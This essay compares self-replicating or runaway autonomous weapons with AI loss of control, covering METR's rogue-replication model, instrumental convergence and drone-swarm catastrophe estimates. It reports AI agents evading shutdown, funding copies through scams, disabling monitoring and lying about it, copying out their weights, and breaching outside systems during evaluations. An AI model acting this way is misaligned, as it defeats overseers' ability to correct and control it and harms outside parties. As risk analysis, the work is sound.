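The program could also leave production alone and infect only the computer that installs software on new drones. The factory would then add infected machines every day while its staff did their normal work. In this case the outbreak would not die out even if the reproduction number R among the drones themselves were zero. Suppose the factory delivers 1,000 infected drones a day, and each day 5 per cent of those in service are cleaned, lost or used up. Their number would level off at

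1,000 ÷ 0.05 = 20,000

and stay there as long as the factory kept running. The numbers are invented, and no such infection of a drone factory is publicly known.

This version meets the condition that new machines replace spent ones, and requires no advance in robotics. But it works only while people believe they still control the drones. Once the drones began to attack the wrong targets, the army would have a strong reason to stop deliveries and inspect the factory's software. The factory would also be much easier to find than drones in flight, and the army could shut it down by cutting the power or sending the staff home.

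## How the scenario compares with AI loss of control

If a simple program infected a drone factory, an army could stop the factory by cutting its power, and the program would do nothing to prevent this. Researchers who study loss of control of AI worry about AI agents that hide, acquire resources and resist shutdown, and most of their scenarios involve no weapons. A runaway weapon is therefore a different danger, although an AI agent that took over an armed fleet would combine the two.

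### METR's model of rogue replication

METR's threat model of rogue replication, published in November 2024, starts with an agent that nobody controls. Someone might steal or publish a model's weights and set an agent running without supervision, or the agent might copy itself out of its developer's servers. The agent earns money, for example through scams, and rents or buys computers to run copies of itself, which earn money for further copies. The copies spread across many places and hide who is paying for the machines, so that the authorities cannot find and shut them all down. In a separate step, a large population of such agents might do serious harm, for instance through cyberattacks.

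The scams could pay for a lot of copies. The FBI recorded about 2.9 billion dollars of losses to business e-mail fraud in 2023. If agents took 5 per cent of that, they would have 145 million dollars a year. At the rental prices Air and colleagues give, running one copy of the largest model in their experiment costs roughly 57,000 dollars a year, so the money would pay for about 2,500 copies. This is only an illustration. The agents would have to compete with existing criminals and keep banks from freezing their accounts.

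Agents can also get people to help them. Grey and Segerie (2025), in *The AI Risk Spectrum*, report that models had already persuaded a person to solve a CAPTCHA (a test meant to keep software out of websites) by claiming to have poor eyesight. A drone with a fixed target rule can't get around obstacles this way.

Surviving in this way requires much more ability than copying files to an open machine. According to Grey and Segerie, it probably requires an agent that can complete tasks lasting weeks. GPT-5, released in August 2025, could complete software tasks that take a person about 2 hours and 17 minutes, with a 50% success rate. If "weeks" means 80 hours of work, the task length would have to double about five times. Bengio and colleagues give an average doubling time of seven months since 2019, at which rate agents would reach 80 hours in the second half of 2028. Air and colleagues give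 a more recent figure of about four months, which would move the date to the spring of 2027. Both dates are rough, since an agent that fails half its tasks might not last long while people are trying to shut it down.

Air and colleagues point out that a rogue agent running on one of the most capable models would also have to copy out or recreate its weights, and might then need specialised hardware to run them. They add that the agent could get around this by training a smaller model to imitate it, or by switching to a different model.

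### What the Safety Report means by loss of control

The *International AI Safety Report*, by Bengio and colleagues, defines loss of control more broadly, as a situation in which one or more AI systems operate outside anyone's control and regaining control is extremely costly or impossible. A system's ability to copy itself is only one of the abilities that could contribute. Others include making long-term plans, deceiving people, recognising when it is being tested and disabling the software that monitors it. The definition leaves out cases in which people gradually hand over so many decisions to AI that they lose control without any system working against them.

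According to the Safety Report, people would lose control of an AI system only if it had the ability to undermine their control, tended to use that ability, and was deployed where it had the opportunity. Experts disagree about how likely this is. Some consider human extinction plausible, while others think that AI will never have the necessary abilities, or that monitoring will catch dangerous behaviour in time.

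In February 2026, Bengio and colleagues judged that existing systems posed no immediate risk of this kind, partly because agents lost track of long tasks and could not adapt to unexpected obstacles. That judgement predates the agent incidents of the following summer.

### Five points of comparison

| | Runaway weapon with a fixed target rule | Rogue replication | Loss of control in the Safety Report |
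|---|---|---|---|
| Intelligence needed | Enough to recognise and hit a target; a simple worm can do the copying | Enough to earn money, obtain computers and maintain copies for weeks | Enough to make long-term plans and defeat attempts to regain control |
| Source of the goal | A person's mistake or malice | A person's instructions or the model's training | A person's instructions or the model's training |
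| Deliberate self-protection | Only what a programmer wrote in | Yes, evading shutdown is part of the model | Yes, in the severe cases |
| Resources | The fleet's own energy and ammunition, and any machines it infects | Money, rented or stolen computers, and people's help | Whatever access people give it or it gains |
| How it kills | With the weapon it controls | It need not kill anyone | Many possible ways, with or without weapons |

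The goals can go wrong in similar ways, even though the systems differ. Bengio and colleagues call it "goal misspecification" when people give a system an imperfect version of what they want. The target rule in the farmland example has this flaw, because it matches buses as well as tanks. In "goal misgeneralisation", the system learns the wrong lesson from its training. In one experiment, researchers trained an agent to collect a coin that was always in the same place. When they moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the old location. Similarly, if every tank in an image-recognition program's training pictures stood in a field, the program might treat other large vehicles in fields as tanks.

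A bigger difference is how the system responds to correction. The faulty target rule causes wrong strikes, but it doesn't lead the system to plan ways to stop people from fixing the rule.

### Instrumental convergence

The main reason to expect such a plan from a more capable system is instrumental convergence, the idea that many different goals give a system the same reasons to keep running, gain resources and prevent changes to its goal. An agent that manages a company's deliveries can't do so while it is off, and extra computers would help it respond faster. It could therefore resist shutdown, much as the weapon in Colijn and Podar's example ignores its recall.

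A simple calculation shows why this might be true of many goals. Suppose shutdown leads to one outcome and staying on allows nine others. If the ten outcomes are ranked randomly for each goal, the top one will require staying on in 90 per cent of cases. If staying on allows 99 outcomes, the figure is 99 per cent. Grey and Segerie cite mathematical work in which Alexander Turner and others prove more general results of this kind.

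The calculation depends on the random order, but developers don't choose goals at random, and they can train a system to accept shutdown. The calculation also describes the best action for a given goal, which a real system may not find. It still shows that developers have to build in indifference to shutdown, at least for a system that plans well.

Grey and Segerie also describe an experiment in which AI agents played hide-and-seek. The agents scored points only for hiding or finding each other, but the hiders learned to lock movable blocks in place as barriers, and the seekers learned to use ramps to get past them. This is good evidence that a simple goal can lead a system to take control of useful objects. Nobody tried to switch the agents off, so the experiment is only weak evidence about how a system would respond to shutdown.

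These reasons do not apply to a weapon that follows a fixed target rule. Turchin's program (find a person, kill, repeat) never compares possible futures. A drone running it would keep searching until its battery ran out and it fell, even with a charger beside it, unless someone had also written a rule for charging. The program also cannot infer that a recall order would end the killing.

A programmer can still give a simple weapon some self-protection. Stuxnet's makers, for example, programmed it to show the plant's operators normal readings while it damaged their centrifuges. Such defences cover only the threats the programmer expected. A capable AI agent might also devise a response when someone tries a new way to stop it.

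Self-protection could also arise through selection. Grey and Segerie argue that copies which hide better or make more money would outlast the others and produce more copies. This requires copies to differ and pass on their differences. Copies of a conventional worm are identical, but the experimental worm that Guan and colleagues built rewrote parts of its own code. In a long outbreak, such a worm might become harder to remove even if no copy reasoned about its survival.

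### Evidence that agents protect themselves

Researchers have seen AI models act against human control, mostly in tests designed to provoke this behavior. Bengio and colleagues describe models that disabled a simulated monitoring system after researchers told them to achieve a goal "at all costs", and then made false statements about what they had done. The instruction was unusually forceful, though military orders can be just as emphatic.

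Air and colleagues cite a 2024 experiment by Ryan Greenblatt and others with Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus. The researchers trained the model further on documents indicating that Anthropic would retrain it to comply with harmful requests. It then copied out its own weights in 35 to 80 per cent of trials, compared with 0.5 per cent without those documents. The difference suggests that what a model has learned about its situation can greatly affect how often it copies out its weights.

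The UK's AI Security Institute reported no spontaneous attempts at self-replication in its evaluations, even as models' scores on the relevant skills rose from 5 to 60 per cent between 2023 and 2025. Models can attempt self-replication under particular conditions, but as of 2025 they seldom seemed to do so otherwise.

In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking part in a cybersecurity evaluation broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. METR investigated and reported in August that about 1,200 agents, which were supposed to be isolated from each other, had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised message board. About 700 of them joined the attack. They seemed to be trying mainly to understand how the evaluation calculated scores.

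Anthropic disclosed the other incident on 30 July. According to Anadolu Agency, three Anthropic models had breached three real organisations during misconfigured evaluations. One of the models, Mythos 5, had uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, a public library of Python software, and the package ran on 15 outside systems.

Both incidents are strong evidence that agents can cross boundaries their developers meant to enforce, and that their software can end up on other people's machines. In the Hugging Face attack, agents with the ordinary goal of getting a good score went after information and access that nobody had offered them, which fits the theory of instrumental convergence in one respect. But neither incident involved weapons, and neither was rogue replication in METR's sense, because no model is reported to have copied its own weights.

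### An agent that takes over weapons

The two dangers would combine if an AI agent with its own goals gained control of an existing fleet. The agent could then use the fleet to kill, and it would add the planning and self-protection that a target rule lacks.

Bengio and colleagues list three features of a deployment that affect the risk: how critical the systems around the AI are, what it can reach, and what it has permission to do. An agent that managed the ground stations in the farmland example would score high on all three, because it would work with weapons, be connected to every drone and be allowed to install software on them. It wouldn't need to break in, because the army would already have given it access.

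Turchin and Denkenberger argue in *Military AI as a Convergent Goal of Self-Improving AI* that some AI systems would seek weapons as a means to their goals. If an AI's goal has no limit in space or time, other powerful actors can get in its way, including owners who might switch it off, governments, and teams building AI systems that might compete with it. The AI would therefore have a reason to acquire the means to defeat them, even if its original goal was to help people. Turchin and Denkenberger also think that an AI project that cooperated with people would have an early advantage, so an army might willingly give such a system its weapons.

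Much of this argument depends on the goal being unlimited. An agent tasked with defending one base until Friday has little reason to confront governments. Turchin and Denkenberger accept that an AI without a reason to seek world power would probably have little effect on global events. Their view seems too reassuring about weapons, because an agent with a modest goal could still do great local harm if it controlled an armed fleet and treated a recall as an obstacle.

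A rogue agent would also have a good reason not to attack. In METR's scenario the agent has to stay hidden, and a drone attack would give every government a motive to search for it and disconnect the computers it uses. Turchin and Denkenberger cite a related argument by the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy, who thinks an AI would be unlikely to build its own military infrastructure because doing so would make it too visible. He expects it to seize existing nuclear weapons instead, or to build very small and sophisticated weapons, perhaps biological ones.

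A capable AI agent might wait to attack until it predicted it could win, while a weapon with a faulty target rule would attack as soon as something matched the rule. The faulty weapon would probably kill sooner, but its failure would be easier to notice. The agent might do nothing visible for a long time, and people could wrongly conclude that it was safe.

### How AI developers rank the danger

Anthropic and OpenAI once treated autonomous replication as an ability that called for special safeguards, but both have since ranked it lower, according to Air and colleagues. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy originally listed replication among the capabilities that would trigger ASL-3, a stricter level of security and safeguards. Version 2.0, in 2024, made it a "checkpoint" that did not by itself require ASL-3. Version 3.0, in 2026, removed it from the ASL-3 thresholds.

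OpenAI made a similar change in the second version of its Preparedness Framework, in 2025. It moved autonomous replication from its "tracked" categories to a list of research topics, so the risk can no longer hold up a model's release. OpenAI tracks only risks that it considers plausible, measurable, severe and new, and whose harm would be immediate or irreversible.

A reasonable argument for the lower rank is that a copy of a model on a rented server does no harm just by existing. To do serious harm, it would need other abilities, such as breaking into computers or helping to make biological weapons, which the companies assess separately. If those assessments trigger strong safeguards first, a separate threshold for replication adds little.

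The argument for a separate self-replication threshold is that copying makes other failures harder to correct. Grey and Segerie argue that once an AI can replicate reliably, its developer can no longer stop it by shutting down servers, and that the loss of control could be permanent. In Scharre's terms, replication would increase the damage potential of any other fault, because it lengthens the time before people can intervene. Because the risk may be impossible to undo, it also seems to meet at least one of OpenAI's own criteria. The case for a separate threshold is stronger now than when OpenAI revised its framework, because in May 2026 experiments by Air and colleagues, models broke into computers and installed working copies there.

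Neither policy would do much about a malicious programmer, who could use an open-weight model. A company's threshold affects only the models it controls.

### Could drone swarms cause a global catastrophe?

People who study global catastrophes also disagree about whether autonomous weapons could cause one. Much of the public argument began with *Slaughterbots*, a fictional video released in 2017 by the Future of Life Institute, an American campaign group. In the video, drones weighing about 100 grams recognise chosen victims, fly at their heads and explode, and terrorists use a swarm of them to attack a university.

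Scharre replied in an article telling readers not to fear slaughterbots. He accepted that small autonomous drones were feasible, but thought the video depended on four doubtful assumptions: that governments would mass-produce such drones as weapons of mass destruction, that nobody would develop effective defences, that armies could not keep the drones away from terrorists, and that terrorists could organise attacks on this scale. Turchin reports that Max Tegmark, Anthony Aguirre and others responded that countries might have good reasons to build huge drone armies, that defence would be difficult, and that terrorists could get hold of many drones.

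The war in Ukraine has since weakened part of Scharre's reply. Governments now mass-produce small attack drones, though they use them mainly against armies, and humans still pilot most of them. Defences have also improved. But jamming, one of the most common defences, does little against a drone that doesn't need a radio link.

Turchin tried to establish the conditions for a global catastrophe caused by drones. They include very cheap, long-range drones that can get past defences, a world war or arms race that leads states to build enormous stocks of them, and a delay of at least several years before superintelligent AI appears. Without the delay, he thought, superintelligence would arrive before anyone could build the swarms. He roughly estimated a 1 per cent chance that such a chain of events would occur and end in human extinction. He considered it much more likely that drones would contribute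 to the collapse of civilisation during a war that also involved nuclear or biological weapons.

His cost estimate assumes that a thousandfold increase in output would cut the price of a drone sevenfold, or about 18 per cent each time production doubles. A drone that costs less than 10 dollars in bulk would then cost about 1.30 dollars, and tens of billions of them would cost around 100 billion dollars. He started from a forecast that consumer drone sales would reach 67 million in 2021. Maas, Matteucci and Cooke, in a chapter on military AI and global catastrophe, put actual sales in 2020 at about 5 million. A thousandfold increase from there gives 5 billion drones, fewer than one for each person on Earth.

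Aguirre makes the case for taking these weapons more seriously in *Why those who care about catastrophic and existential risk should care about autonomous weapons*. He defines a weapon of mass destruction as one with which a single person can kill many others without an army to help. He assumes that a small killer drone could cost 100 dollars, that delivering it would double the price, and that half of the attacks would succeed:

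cost per death = (100 × 2) ÷ 0.5 = 400 dollars

At that rate, killing 100,000 people would cost 40 million dollars, and he thinks the drones might fit in a single shipping container. Such a swarm could target people by ethnicity or uniform and leave buildings intact. He believes this would make people more willing to use it than a nuclear weapon.

Maas and colleagues compare his figure with the cost of nuclear weapons. An American Minuteman III missile with three warheads costs about $48.5 million, and estimates for one North Korean warhead range from $18 million to $53 million. They conclude that swarms might be somewhat, but not dramatically, less cost-effective than existing weapons of mass destruction. States that already have nuclear weapons would therefore gain little by replacing them with drones. A group that cannot obtain nuclear material might see the comparison differently.

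Maas and colleagues mainly doubted that an attack could be large enough to cause a global catastrophe, which they defined as an event that kills at least a million people across several regions within a few years. They thought catastrophic numbers of attack drones would be hard to obtain because a 2019 estimate suggested that the world's armies would buy only about 2,000 over the following decade. They also thought a terrorist group would struggle to prepare such a large attack unnoticed.

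Ukraine alone planned to buy 4.5 million small attack drones in 2025, more than 2,000 times the earlier forecast for the whole world over ten years. At Aguirre's success rate, two million drones could kill a million people, but that rate looks too high for drones like these. By most estimates, Russia's total losses in the war, including the wounded, are far below the number of drones Ukraine planned to buy that year. Soldiers are harder targets than unprotected civilians, so this comparison doesn't show how many people the drones would kill in a city, but it suggests that delivery and defence are now greater barriers than manufacturing.

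Maas and colleagues think military AI is more likely to contribute to a global catastrophe through nuclear weapons, for instance by making nuclear escalation more likely. Aguirre, who has a similar concern, cites estimates of 0.5 to 20 per cent for the chance of nuclear war between major powers over the next few decades, and of one to seven billion deaths in the first year of such a war. If autonomous weapons raised that chance by a tenth, expected deaths would rise by between 500,000 and 140 million. The range is so wide that the calculation mainly shows that a small increase in the risk of nuclear war could outweigh the soldiers' lives that such weapons might save.

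### Which arguments depend on replication

Aguirre explicitly excludes cyberweapons, and his argument about cheap mass killing assumes only a large stock of drones and someone willing to launch them. Scharre's objections and the production barriers that Maas and colleagues describe also concern stocks of weapons. The argument about nuclear escalation requires neither replication nor a large stock, since a few weapons could start a war if they struck the wrong target in a crisis. People can therefore reject the self-replicating scenario and still regard autonomous weapons as a catastrophic risk.

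Turchin's conditions also mostly concern weapon stocks, but he lists hackers and advanced AI among those who might take over a robot army that somebody else built. Maas and colleagues likewise mention that terrorists might use cyberattacks to gain control of existing fleets. Neither route strictly requires a program that copies itself, because an attacker could break into each fleet separately. Only the "narrow AI virus" that Turchin and Denkenberger described in 2018 depends on such a program.

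Even a successful virus would need the drones to exist already. Suppose ten armies each own 200,000 armed drones that can attack without a pilot. Buying or building two million drones would be expensive and hard to hide. An attacker could avoid this with a program that spread through all ten armies, but the program would have to get past ten sets of defences and work on every type of drone. If it reached only one army, it would control 200,000 drones, which could kill 100,000 people at Aguirre's success rate.
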